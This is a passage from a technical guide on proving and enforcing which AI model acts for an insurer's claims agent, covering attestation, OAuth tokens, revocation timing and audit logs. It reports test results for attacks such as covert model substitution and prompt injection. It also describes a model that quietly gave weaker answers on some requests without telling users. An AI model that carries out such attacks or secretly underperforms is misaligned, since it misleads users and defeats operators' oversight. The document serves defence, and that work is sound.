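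A fifth component keeps a signed log and blocks nothing. The security tests used two of the organisations and 14 attacks. They ran each attack in five wordings on five agent models, and repeated each combination three times. A panel of five judge models decided by majority whether the system had stopped each attempt. The table gives the percentage stopped for six of the attacks and for all 14 together.

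| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a credential | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Unauthorised delegation | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Replayed transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
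| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The identity and certificate checks never stopped a replaced model, because the agent's key and certificate hadn't changed and the substitute did its job normally. The attestation check did not stop unauthorised delegation. These results support requiring both proofs before granting access. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the data mislead the agent, succeeded about half the time even with every check on, so an approved model with a valid delegation can still make a bad payment.

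The totals are not exact because Nguyen and Husain inferred some values for three attacks from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they measured in full, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no check targets still moved by 10 to 25 points, which they treat as noise. The agents completed 91% of legitimate tasks without the checks and 92% with them.

The perfect score against replaced models shows that a check is useful, but not that the evidence would withstand an attack. The simulation ran in a single process, which compared the running model with the approved one and produced no signed report. That comparison took 0.2 of the roughly 174 microseconds that all the checks added to a request, so the measured time doesn't include hashing weights or collecting hardware evidence.

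Nguyen and Husain also released a package that is closer to what the insurer needs. The caller's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the identity token, and the caller's host signs a report of what is running now. A compromised host could falsify that report. The results above come from the simulation rather than the package.

A verifier can measure the model through its outputs instead of trusting the host's report. Coslett's technical note *Measured Model Substitution Under Valid Agent Credentials* (2026), from the same series as *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, applies this approach to an attack in which the model is replaced while the agent's credentials remain valid. Coslett has a commercial interest in the approach, with four patent applications pending.

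The time each check takes limits where the insurer could use such a measurement. If a check took six seconds on one GPU, running one for each of 10,000 claims a day would keep that GPU busy for almost 17 hours. Checking a server every five minutes would take only 2% of the GPU's time, but would miss a model swapped in and out between checks.

### Where to enforce the rule

#### At each resource

The payment service can verify everything itself and query the policy engine on each request. It has the exact amount and claim, and its decision covers only that request. The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API (AuthZEN) gives services a standard way to query an external engine, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST. With one shared engine, the insurer can keep its list of approved models in one place.

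However, each service must be changed to parse attestation results, trust the verifier's key and handle a refusal. Nine services call the inference server or accept calls from it, so this takes nine projects, and only the services whose projects are finished are protected. A proxy in front of an old service can do the checking instead, provided all traffic to the service goes through it. The proxy must also be able to parse the request to find the payment amount.

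#### At the authorisation server

Many services already accept OAuth access tokens, so the insurer can instead apply the rule when it issues the token. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets a client trade one token for another with narrower rights. The request contains a subject token, which shows whose authority the client is using, and can include an actor token, which shows who is acting. For the €400 payment:

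1. Model A proposes the payment, and the inference server signs a receipt.
2. The agent authenticates to the authorisation server with its SVID. It sends the handler's token as the subject token, its own identity token as the actor token, and the receipt and attestation result in an additional parameter.
3. The authorisation server verifies them all and applies the four conditions.
4. If they hold, it issues a token for this payment alone.
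5. The payment service checks the token and compares its claim number and amount with the request.

The new token's contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.insurer.example",
  "sub": "handler-117",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims" },
  "aud": "https://payments.insurer.example",
  "exp": 1796634060,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO..." },             # the agent's key
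  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "claim_payment", "claim": "48213",
    "amount": "400.00", "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "model_digest": "sha256:9f3c...",        # CUSTOM
  "model_evidence": "tdx"                  # CUSTOM
}
```

The `authorization_details` field comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST recommends over broad, static scopes. The `cnf` field ties the token to the agent's key, so someone who steals the token can't use it without that key.

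The payment service needs no attestation code, but it must reject tokens that lack the `model_digest` claim. Token exchange has no standard parameter for attestation, and OAuth servers ignore parameters they don't recognise. An authorisation server that doesn't support attestation would therefore issue a token without checking the model.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a working example of a related idea, built on AWS to distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an AI agent on the engineer's laptop. A small program looks for environment variables that agents set. Apple's App Attest service lets the identity provider confirm that the request came from an untampered copy of that program, and the provider then adds the agent's name and session to the token it issues. AWS copies these claims into its audit log and can use them in access policies.

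Steele's log entry also records that the program learned about the agent from environment variables, which a malicious agent could hide. The `model_evidence` field above similarly records where the model digest came from, so that an auditor can tell a digest that Intel TDX hardware attested from one that someone copied out of a configuration file.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, goes further and ties the exchanged token to the TEE's measurement, so that a compromised program elsewhere on the host can't reuse it. Each of these tokens authorises one class of action for a short period. This reduces requests to the authorisation server, but a token can still be used for a time after the decision behind it changes. Sharma estimates the exposure as the rate of actions multiplied by the delay before the new decision takes effect. At 10,000 claims a day, a general payment token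 that lasted five minutes would let about 35 more claims through after the security team withdrew a model. The single-payment token described above avoids most of this exposure.

Automatic renewal can widen the gap. AWS's IAM Credential Broker, which entered preview in November 2026, gives workloads short-lived tokens for outside systems such as Salesforce and limits them to the permissions of the user they act for. Once the user has approved access, the broker renews the tokens in the background, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. This is convenient for long tasks, but the model could change after the user's approval, so an insurer that relies on such a service should repeat the model check at every renewal.

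#### At a key service

A key service can enforce the rule by withholding a decryption key. Suppose the insurer encrypts the medical reports for each claim under a separate key. The inference server creates a key pair inside its TEE and sends the key service its evidence, the public key and the handler's delegation. If all four conditions hold, the key service encrypts the claim's key with that public key. Model B doesn't get the claim's key, so it can't read the report. A check at the payment service would stop only the payment.

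The document store barely changes, because it holds encrypted files and returns them as before. Most of the changes are in the programs that read the files, since each needs a way to obtain keys and decrypt the contents. Searching inside documents stops working unless the search tool also gets keys. The insurer can't take a key back, so a server that obtained one legitimately can read the report it unlocks until the server discards the key.

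Releasing a key for payments would be a mistake. If the bank requires a signature, the key service should hold the signing key and sign each approved payment itself.

The server requests the key to model A's weight files before it has read them in decrypted form, and no handler or claim is involved at that point. The key service can therefore check the workload and its loader, but not the delegation or a digest of the decrypted weights. As with NVIDIA's design, the insurer still needs another check to establish which model produced a particular proposal.

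| Place | What existing services must do | How long a decision lasts | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each resource | Verify attestation results and query the policy engine | One request | Protect services that nobody has updated |
| Authorisation server | Accept OAuth tokens and enforce their limits | Until the token expires | React to a model change after it issues the token |
| Key service for data | Store encrypted data, and decrypt it when reading | As long as the workload keeps the key | Control actions that need no secret data |
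| Key service for weights | Nothing, outside the model servers | As long as the server keeps the weights | Check the user's delegation |

For most enterprises, the authorisation server is the best place to start, because one change there protects many services. The insurer could add a separate check for large amounts at the payment service and use data keys for medical reports.

### When the verifier is down

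Under the policy above, the agent can keep making small payments for ten minutes after the last evidence and larger ones for one minute. After that, the insurer must either deny requests or allow some of them without current evidence.

Sharma's design stops the agent if a network failure outlasts the 60-second interval between hardware checks. It spaces the checks out because each remote attestation takes more than 200 milliseconds. Sharma's example is an agent that recommends drug doses for children with cancer, where stopping is better than acting on outdated rules. The design assumes that a clinician can take over. Sharma has not yet tested the design's speed on production hardware.

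A late payment is an annoyance for the insurer, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster, which favours denying large payments. However, denying all payments during a two-hour outage would send about 830 claims to handlers, and NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Full denial could therefore lead to inattentive handlers approving payments in place of the unverified model.

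A reasonable compromise lets the agent read files and prepare proposals during an outage, and pay up to €100 per claim until the total reaches €10,000. Whoever runs model B has a reason to cause an outage, perhaps by flooding the verifier with requests. The insurer should therefore allow only what it would let an unknown model do, and treat the €10,000 as money it could lose. The payment service must also check for itself whether the verifier is down, because otherwise a server with a bad result could get access by reporting an outage. A server whose last result showed an unapproved model should get none of this access.

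### AIMS

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is an IETF framework for fitting these parts together. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a conceptual model that an enterprise can build from existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the drafters' side, says the framework avoids new protocols because agent identity has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

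AIMS stacks six layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. From the bottom up, they are:

| Layer | Function in AIMS | Where the insurer's model check could go |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives each agent exactly one stable name, such as a SPIFFE ID | Nowhere, if the name stays the same across models |
| Credentials | Bind the name to a key and may carry other attributes | An attribute with the model digest |
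| Provisioning | Assesses the workload, then issues and renews its credentials | A refusal to issue an SVID for an unapproved model |
| Authentication | Proves the agent's identity through mutual TLS or signed requests | An attestation result beside the signed request |
| Authorisation | Decides what the agent may access | The four conditions |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | Changes decisions as behaviour or system state changes | Withdrawal of access after a model change |

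Policy and compliance run alongside all six.

Attestation belongs mainly to provisioning, where it is called posture assessment. The issuer evaluates signals about the agent and its environment, such as TEE evidence, software measurements and records of where the software came from. These signals can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name and attributes go into it, and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues suggest using several independent signals when the risk is high, but don't require a particular mechanism, evidence format or verifier.

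AIMS doesn't list the model among its signals, but the list ends with a general category that could include a model digest. The insurer's design is therefore compatible with AIMS, but so is a deployment that never checks the model. AIMS treats the language model as a separate system that the agent calls. It gives the agent an identity that the model's service can check, but provides no equivalent proof of which model answered.

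AIMS's one firm requirement about the model is that it must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could cause the model to reveal them. At the insurer, model A may propose a payment, but only the agent's ordinary code should hold the keys and attach the tokens.

These details come from the July 2026 text. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, so the insurer should check the current version before building on it.

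### What AWS and NIST cover

AWS has begun to offer the workload part of the rule as a cloud service. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that AWS announced a feature at re:Invent 2026 that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Previously, access policies could not distinguish between agents that shared an AWS role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the preview distinguishes them by using attestation information from the service that runs each workload. Policies can refer to each agent's identity, and the audit log attributes actions to it. Outside services can check the same identity through tokens and certificates that follow the SPIFFE specification.

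*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS compares the workload's environment with an identity template before it issues a credential. The preview supports Amazon's Kubernetes service and two parts of its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Tokens last up to an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, compared with one hour in SPIRE, but an administrator can shorten them to one hour.

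None of this identifies a model, so the gap in SPIRE's own checks remains. The insurer could use the AWS identity to meet the workload condition but would need its own verifier for the model.

NIST's guidance is broader and less specific. Booth (2026) wrote the October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the post's ten tenets. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. The system should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a tamper-evident record that the agent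 can't alter.

Stopping a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own authority, requires several principles to work together. NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. The insurer's rule has the same structure but adds a condition about the model. Biometric Update's summary doesn't cover proof of which model an agent uses.

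NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans to run demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practice guide with example architectures. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis, so enterprises can still ask for those architectures to include model attestation. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's new official term for AI.

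## Updating, expiring and withdrawing models

The insurer will replace model A many times and will occasionally have to stop a model within minutes. Both tasks require changing approvals, credentials and servers in the right order.

### Replacing A with A.1

Six replicas (identical copies) of the inference server run model A under the name `/inference/claims`. The insurer can move them to A.1, whose digest begins with `b27e`, in this order:

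1. The model team signs A.1's manifest and registers the digest. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate for this point. It checks signed claims about the model's training data, code and security scans, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. They have not yet tested the gate, and they accept that such checks can miss a subtle backdoor, so the insurer still has to test how A.1 behaves.
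2. The insurer approves A.1 alongside A, first in the payment service's table of limits, then on the verifier's list and last in SPIRE.
3. One replica starts with A.1 while all six of A's keep working.
4. The platform team confirms that the new replica's attestation result shows `b27e`, that it has an SVID, and that a test claim gets through the payment service.
5. The other replicas follow one at a time. Each old one finishes its open requests before it stops.
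6. The insurer withdraws A.

After step 2, the new SPIRE entry normally reaches every machine within about ten seconds. But a SPIRE agent that has repeatedly failed to reach the server may wait up to four minutes before it tries again, according to SPIFFE. The rollout script should therefore check that the entry has arrived before step 3.

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| Starting A.1 before approving it | The new replicas get no SVID. If the rollout stops A's replicas first, nothing answers claims. |
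| Approving A.1 in SPIRE before the payment service | A.1 gets an SVID and takes traffic, but the payment service refuses its proposals. A health check that tests only the connection still passes. |
| Deleting A's entry while its replicas are working | They keep the certificates they hold, so they fail 30 to 60 minutes later, at different times. |
| Withdrawing A before confirming A.1 | A rollback needs a new approval in the middle of an incident. |

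While both models run, a €3,000 payment succeeds only if the claim reaches A, because A.1 has a €1,000 limit. A handler may therefore get a refused claim paid by resubmitting it. The gateway can prevent this by sending large claims only to A. The insurer can't withdraw A until someone raises A.1's limit or handlers are ready to take every payment above €1,000.

The logs need more than the SPIFFE ID during this period:

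```
10:02:11  /inference/claims  serial 5e01...  model 9f3c...  claim 48213  pay €400
10:02:14  /inference/claims  serial 77b4...  model b27e...  claim 48220  pay €950
10:02:19  /inference/claims  serial 5e01...  model 9f3c...  claim 48226  pay €3,000
```

Without the serial and model columns, all three lines would seem to come from the same server.

### Four clocks

After a model changes, old proofs about it continue to work for a while. Four separate clocks determine how long.

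| Clock | Starts when | Example value | SPIRE default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since measurement | The loader examines the weights | A new measurement every 10 minutes | None, because SPIRE doesn't measure models |
| Life of the attestation result | The hardware signs the evidence | 15 minutes | None |
| Life of the SVID | SPIRE signs it | 60 minutes | 60 minutes for a certificate, 5 for a JWT-SVID |
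| Life of an open connection | The two sides finish the TLS handshake | 30 minutes | None, because applications and proxies decide |

These example values would suit the document store. The payment service's limits on the age of evidence are stricter.

The result is valid for five minutes longer than the measurement interval so that one slow measurement doesn't cause an outage. This period should start at the time of measurement, but a standard result may not include that time. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a format that requires the time the verifier issued the result, makes the expiry time optional, and has no dedicated field for the time of measurement. The insurer's verifier should copy the measurement time from the evidence into the result, and services should refuse results without it.

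TLS normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection opened one minute before the certificate expires can continue long afterwards. Some software lets an administrator limit how long a connection lasts. The sample settings in *Configuration Reference*, from a small open-source project, force a reconnection after 300 seconds.

### How long a swap can go unnoticed

In the worst case, someone swaps in model B just after a check. If the document store checks the attestation result on every request, events run as follows:

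- Minute 0: The loader measures model A, and the verifier issues a result that is valid until minute 15. The swap happens moments later.
- Minute 10: The next measurement finds model B, and the verifier refuses to issue a new result. The old one still works.
- Minute 15: The old result expires, and the store refuses the server.

The exposure is therefore 15 minutes. If the verifier can cancel the old result as soon as it finds model B, the exposure falls to about 10 minutes plus the time the cancellation takes to arrive. Expiry still matters as a fallback, because an attacker may be able to block the second measurement or the cancellation.

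If the insurer checks the model only when it issues an SVID, the server can use its certificate for 60 minutes and open a last connection just before the end:

60 minutes (SVID) + 30 minutes (connection) = 90 minutes

| Where the insurer checks the model | Longest exposure | Claims in that time, at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, with immediate revocation | About 10 minutes | 69 |
| Every request | 15 minutes | 104 |
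| When it issues a five-minute access token | 15 + 5 = 20 minutes | 139 |
| When a connection opens | 15 + 30 = 45 minutes | 313 |
| Only when it issues an SVID | 60 + 30 = 90 minutes | 625 |

This table assumes that every measurement examines the weights again. If a loader hashed the files only at startup and then signed the stored digest every ten minutes, it would keep reporting model A after an attacker had overwritten it in memory. Rehashing model A would take 70 seconds, or about 12% of each interval, and the loader would have to hash the copy in GPU memory.

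The 90-minute limit also depends on a new check for every new SVID, but SPIRE renews SVIDs over an open connection without one. If someone swaps the model without restarting the server, renewals could continue indefinitely and the limit wouldn't apply. An issuer that requires fresh evidence for each certificate, as Novak and colleagues propose, restores the limit.

Shorter-lived certificates reduce the exposure. SPIFFE lets an administrator set the certificate lifetime for each entry, so the inference servers could have ten-minute certificates while other workloads keep the default. With connections capped at five minutes, the exposure would fall from 90 minutes to 15. But the SPIRE agent would renew each certificate only five minutes before it expired, so a SPIRE outage longer than that would stop the inference servers too. The four-minute retry delay could then keep them down after SPIRE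 recovered, unless the insurer shortened it.

Settings meant to keep workloads running through outages can delay the detection of a model swap. SPIRE's availability target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate must last at least 12 hours longer than the target. An administrator who used the target would need 36-hour certificates, and a swap could go unnoticed for 36.5 hours if only certificate issuance depended on the model.

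### Telling services to stop trusting a model

To withdraw a model before these time limits expire, the insurer has to notify the services that rely on it. The Shared Signals Framework provides a common way to send such notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events for it. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications that September.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transmitter sends signed event tokens to receivers. It can push each event over HTTP or let receivers poll for new ones. Polling once a minute would extend the exposure by up to a minute. An event's subject can be a person, a device, a session or a "robotic" principal, so it can be a workload.

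Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types, none of them about AI models. Three could serve the insurer:

- A session-revoked event ends sessions that belong to the subject. If it named only `/inference/claims`, it could cut off all six replicas because of one bad one.
- A token-claims-change event gives new values for claims in a token, such as the custom `model_digest` claim.
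- A credential-change event can give the serial number of one certificate, so it can single out one replica.

For one replica with the wrong model, the third is the best fit. The insurer's event could look like this, with the event type's address shortened:

```
{
  "iss": "https://verifier.insurer.example",
  "jti": "c1f0...",
  "iat": 1796634605,
  "aud": "https://documents.insurer.example",
  "txn": "model-incident-91",
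  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://spire.insurer.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/inference/claims"
  },
  "events": {
    ".../event-type/credential-change": {
      "credential_type": "x509",
      "change_type": "revoke",
      "x509_serial": "77b4...",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Measured model is not approved" },
      "event_timestamp": 1796634600
    }
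  }
}
```

The verifier must look up the serial number in the issuer's records. The subject uses the `iss_sub` format because *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, requires receivers to support it. The profile doesn't require them to support the URI format, which would otherwise be the natural choice for a SPIFFE ID. A custom event type defined by the insurer, such as "model changed", would be clearer to readers but would work only with receivers programmed to handle it.

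The framework lets each deployment choose whether to treat an event as information or as an instruction to act. Kasselman and colleagues are stricter for AI agents and forbid recipients to keep using cached decisions or tokens that a notice has made invalid. For the insurer, this means that the document store must reject the serial number, discard saved attestation results and close open connections, which could otherwise continue after the withdrawal.

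#### Why a locally checked token stays valid

A service can check a signed access token without contacting another system, by verifying the signature with a stored public key and reading the expiry time. Neither changes when the insurer withdraws a model, so a service that checks tokens this way and receives no events will accept the token until it expires.

The alternative is introspection, where the service checks with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. A revocation then takes effect at the next request, but each check adds a round trip and makes the service depend on that server. The insurer could use introspection for large payments and short-lived tokens validated locally for reading files.

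The problem is worse with tokens that an agent can narrow and pass to another agent without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation along such a chain as largely unsolved and suggests limiting the number of times a credential can be used. A token that works for only 20 payments limits the damage no matter how late the revocation arrives. But if several services accept the token, they need to share a count of its uses, which requires some of the communication that local checking avoids.

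#### The order for an emergency

South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity and permissions, and the same distinction applies to models. If the insurer revokes a server's certificate while the model is still on the approved list, the server can attest again and get a new certificate within seconds. In an emergency, the security team should first take the digest off the list, then delete the SPIRE entry, and finally send the revocation events.

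### Who owns the approved list

The security team should own one signed list of approved digests, and the verifier, the SPIRE entries and the payment policy should all take their values from it. If each service kept its own list, exposure during an urgent withdrawal would last until the slowest owner updated theirs.

The list's owner doesn't have to make every decision about it. The model team can propose A.1 and supply the test results. The payment service's owners should set its payment limit, because they are responsible for the losses. Two people from different teams should approve each new digest, but any on-call security engineer should be able to suspend one alone. A mistaken approval could do much more harm than a mistaken suspension, which wastes some handlers' time.

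The deployment pipeline must not have permission to edit the list. Otherwise, someone who took over the pipeline could approve model B, deploy it and pass every check. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping access policy in a versioned, reviewable form, which also lets an investigator see what the list contained on a given day.

### Telling a rollback from an attack

When a server goes back from model A.1 to model A, the evidence looks the same whether an engineer is fixing a fault or an attacker wants to exploit an old weakness. In both cases, it is a genuine measurement of a model that the insurer once approved. To distinguish them, the insurer needs a signed record that someone with authority ordered the change.

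The list can support this by giving A a status after the rollout. "Standby" would mean that the insurer may return to A, and "withdrawn" that it may not. While A is on standby, its digest stays on file but its SPIRE entry is removed, so restarting a server with A's files doesn't produce an SVID. Recreating the entry requires a rollback order with two signatures. This takes the engineers a few minutes longer than if the entry had been left in place, but it means that someone who can only restart servers can't choose the model.

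| Model that appears | Signed order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, on standby | Yes | Issue the SVID and apply A's payment limits |
| A, on standby | No | Refuse, and ask whoever restarted the server |
| A, withdrawn for a security fault | Yes or no | Refuse and investigate, including the order if there is one |
| A digest that was never on the list | Yes or no | Refuse and investigate |

The rollback order should also suspend A.1. Otherwise, an autoscaler may start A.1 again from the old deployment settings when traffic rises.

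### What an audit record needs

After the rollback, the insurer has to find the claims that A.1 handled. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record: the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action and decision, a time and transaction identifier, any assessment of the system's state that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. The assessment could include a model digest, but they don't require one, so a compliant log might not show which model acted.

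The insurer's record for one payment could be:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:02:14Z",
  "transaction": "pay-7731",
  "agent": "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims",
  "on_behalf_of": "handler-117",
  "resource": "https://payments.insurer.example",
  "action": "pay EUR 950.00 on claim 48220",
  "decision": "allow",
  "model_server": "spiffe://insurer.example/inference/claims",
  "server_cert_serial": "77b4...",
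  "model_digest": "sha256:b27e...",
  "model_evidence": "tdx",
  "measured_at": "2026-12-07T09:57:40Z",
  "verifier": "insurer-verifier, build 2.3",
  "appraisal_policy": "claims-models/41",
  "receipt_hash": "sha256:d90a..."
}
```

The last eight fields concern the model. The policy identifier shows which version of the approved list the verifier used, which matters if A.1 was approved that morning and suspended by noon. Fossati and colleagues require a result to identify the verifier but make the policy identifiers and a copy of the raw evidence optional. The insurer should ask for both and store the evidence separately, so that an auditor can repeat the verifier's judgement. It must also keep A.1's manifest, because nobody can tell from a digest alone which files it covers.

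Revocations need records too. Shared signals for events with the same cause can carry the same `txn` value, which an investigator can use to connect the failed measurement to each closed connection. SPIRE's own audit log is off by default, so the insurer should turn it on before the first rollout.

Even a complete log shows only which model was running at the last measurement. If a server was running the expected model, A, when measured at 10:00 and model B when measured at 10:10, the log will list A for every payment in between, though B may have proposed some of them. The insurer should mark all of that server's payments from those ten minutes as doubtful and have handlers review them.

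## Connecting models run by another company

Suppose the insurer shuts down its own inference servers and has the claims agent use a commercial model API. The agent sends its prompt to the insurer's model gateway, the gateway forwards it to `api.provider.example`, and the provider's model proposes the payment. The weights, the GPUs and the loader now belong to the provider.

SPIRE still covers the insurer's part of the path. It can prove to the payment service that a request came from `/agents/claims`, and prove to the agent that it has reached `/gateway/models`. If the gateway's routing table is part of its container image and the registration entry requires that image's digest, the insurer also knows which model the gateway requests.

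SPIRE can't examine anything past the gateway, because the insurer has no SPIRE agent on the provider's machines. The gateway checks an ordinary web certificate, which shows only that it is connected to whoever controls the provider's domain name. The provider recognises the insurer by an API key or by a token that the provider issues in exchange for one of the insurer's own credentials. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes this exchange, which cloud companies call workload identity federation. The exchange removes the need for a long-lived secret, but it identifies the insurer to the provider and gives the insurer no information about the model.

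### What SPIFFE federation adds

A certificate from the trust domain `provider.example` normally fails at the insurer, whose workloads hold only the insurer's own trust bundle. SPIFFE federation lets two trust domains exchange these bundles of public keys:

1. Each company's SPIRE server publishes its bundle at an HTTPS address.
2. The other company's server fetches the bundle and keeps checking for new keys. It authenticates the address by a web certificate or by an SVID from the other domain. With an SVID, the companies have to pass on the first bundle some other way.
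3. The insurer chooses which workloads may use the provider's keys. For the gateway, this takes one more option in its registration entry, `-federatesWith spiffe://provider.example`.
4. The gateway and the provider's server connect by mutual TLS, and each checks the other's certificate against the other domain's bundle.

No private keys change hands, and neither company can issue names in the other's domain.

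The gateway can now confirm that the provider's SPIRE issued the name `spiffe://provider.example/inference/large` to the gateway's peer. As with any SVID, the name doesn't show what its registration entry required, and the peer may be a load balancer that doesn't run a model. Federation gives the insurer a more specific name than a web certificate does, but the provider can still change the weights without changing the name.

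Segat traces the problem to SPIRE's design, in which the SPIRE agent runs on the same machine as the workload it checks. A company outside the domain can't repeat that check, so it has to trust the whole domain. Remote attestation would let it assess a single workload, if it trusts the verifier. In the schemes Segat reviews, each pair of companies has to configure that trust in advance. Segat proposes a distributed ledger on which many domains could agree on which verifiers to trust, but an insurer with three model providers can manage three verifier keys by hand.

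### The model name in the response

The weakest evidence is the model name in the provider's response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the `model` field in its API gives the name of the model that produced the message, even if the customer requested another.

The two can differ because recent Claude models have safety classifiers that may decline a request, and a customer can have the API retry it on a different model. A medical claim could trigger this, since Anthropic warns that legitimate life-sciences work sometimes sets off the biology classifier. Several details matter to a gateway that records the model:

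- In a streamed response, the first event may name the requested model before another model takes over partway through. The gateway has to read the marker at the handover and the usage record at the end.
- After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These responses have no handover marker, although the `model` field is still correct.
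- With the default setting, Anthropic chooses the fallback model and may change its choice. The insurer should list fallback models that it has approved, or accept the refusal.

The route to the model can also affect which model answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, in the documentation for its Inspect evaluation tool, notes that the tool's fallback option has no effect on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Azure. The same prompt could therefore get an answer from a second model through one route and a refusal through another. Inspect records which model served each generation, and the insurer's gateway should do the same.

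The model name in the response is an ordinary string, and the response format doesn't tie it to a set of weights. A reseller between the insurer and the provider could rewrite it. The insurer should record the evidence type as `provider-reported` and set a lower payment limit for it than for a measured digest.

The service can also change without users noticing, even when the model's name is correct. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model by design gave weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. According to the newsletter article *Grounded*, Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After developers protested, it apologised and promised to make all fallbacks visible.

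### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). By 9:59 p.m., according to *Grounded*, API calls to either model returned a 404 error that directed users to Claude Opus 4.8.

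An application that requested Fable 5 by name therefore got an error instead of being silently switched to another model. Easton's blog post *A US export directive swapped the model running me* is written in the voice of an agent that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Easton points out that the only evidence of the change was the operator's word. The post attributes the change to the directive, but since requests for Fable 5 returned errors, the operator or its platform probably changed a setting.

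The insurer can control that kind of change. If its gateway retried failed requests on any available model, claims would have gone to an unapproved model that evening, even though every SVID was valid. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to review their model names, aliases, routing and fallback behaviour. The insurer should require the same two-person approval for the gateway's aliases and fallback rules as for its model list. It should also approve a standby model from another provider in advance, because less than five hours is too short to test one.

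Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce, so access could be interrupted again.

Fable 5 came back under the same name with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless coding requests more often. The digest of its weights might not have changed. A digest also might not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards but shares the same underlying model. When the insurer buys a model as a service, the provider's statement should cover the safeguards and routing as well as the weights.

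### A receipt signed by the provider

Easton proposes that the provider sign each answer together with the request's hash, the model's name and the time, and notes that the provider already has all four values. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format has fields for these values. A reseller or a compromised gateway could discard such a receipt but not forge one. The claims agent could pass the receipt to the payment service, and the insurer could produce it later in a dispute.

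The signature doesn't prove that the model name is correct, because the provider could lie or make a mistake. If the signing software copies the name from the request, it will sign the wrong name whenever the router chooses another model, so the name has to come from the process that ran the model.

The insurer also has to check whose key signed the receipt. *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) defines receipts that need no special hardware. It reports that they were in production use by June and that signing added 0.785 milliseconds per fragment of output. A signed manifest gives the model's name, the hash of its weights and its quantisation. Rotzin counts model substitution among the threats the scheme covers, but acknowledges that trust depends on how the operator manages its keys. The receipts can therefore expose a substitution by someone who lacks the key, but not one by the operator.

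An orchestrating agent signs Rotzin's sample receipt, which names a Claude model and includes a hash of the model's weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so an outside agent could only repeat a hash that someone else supplied.

### A receipt backed by a TEE

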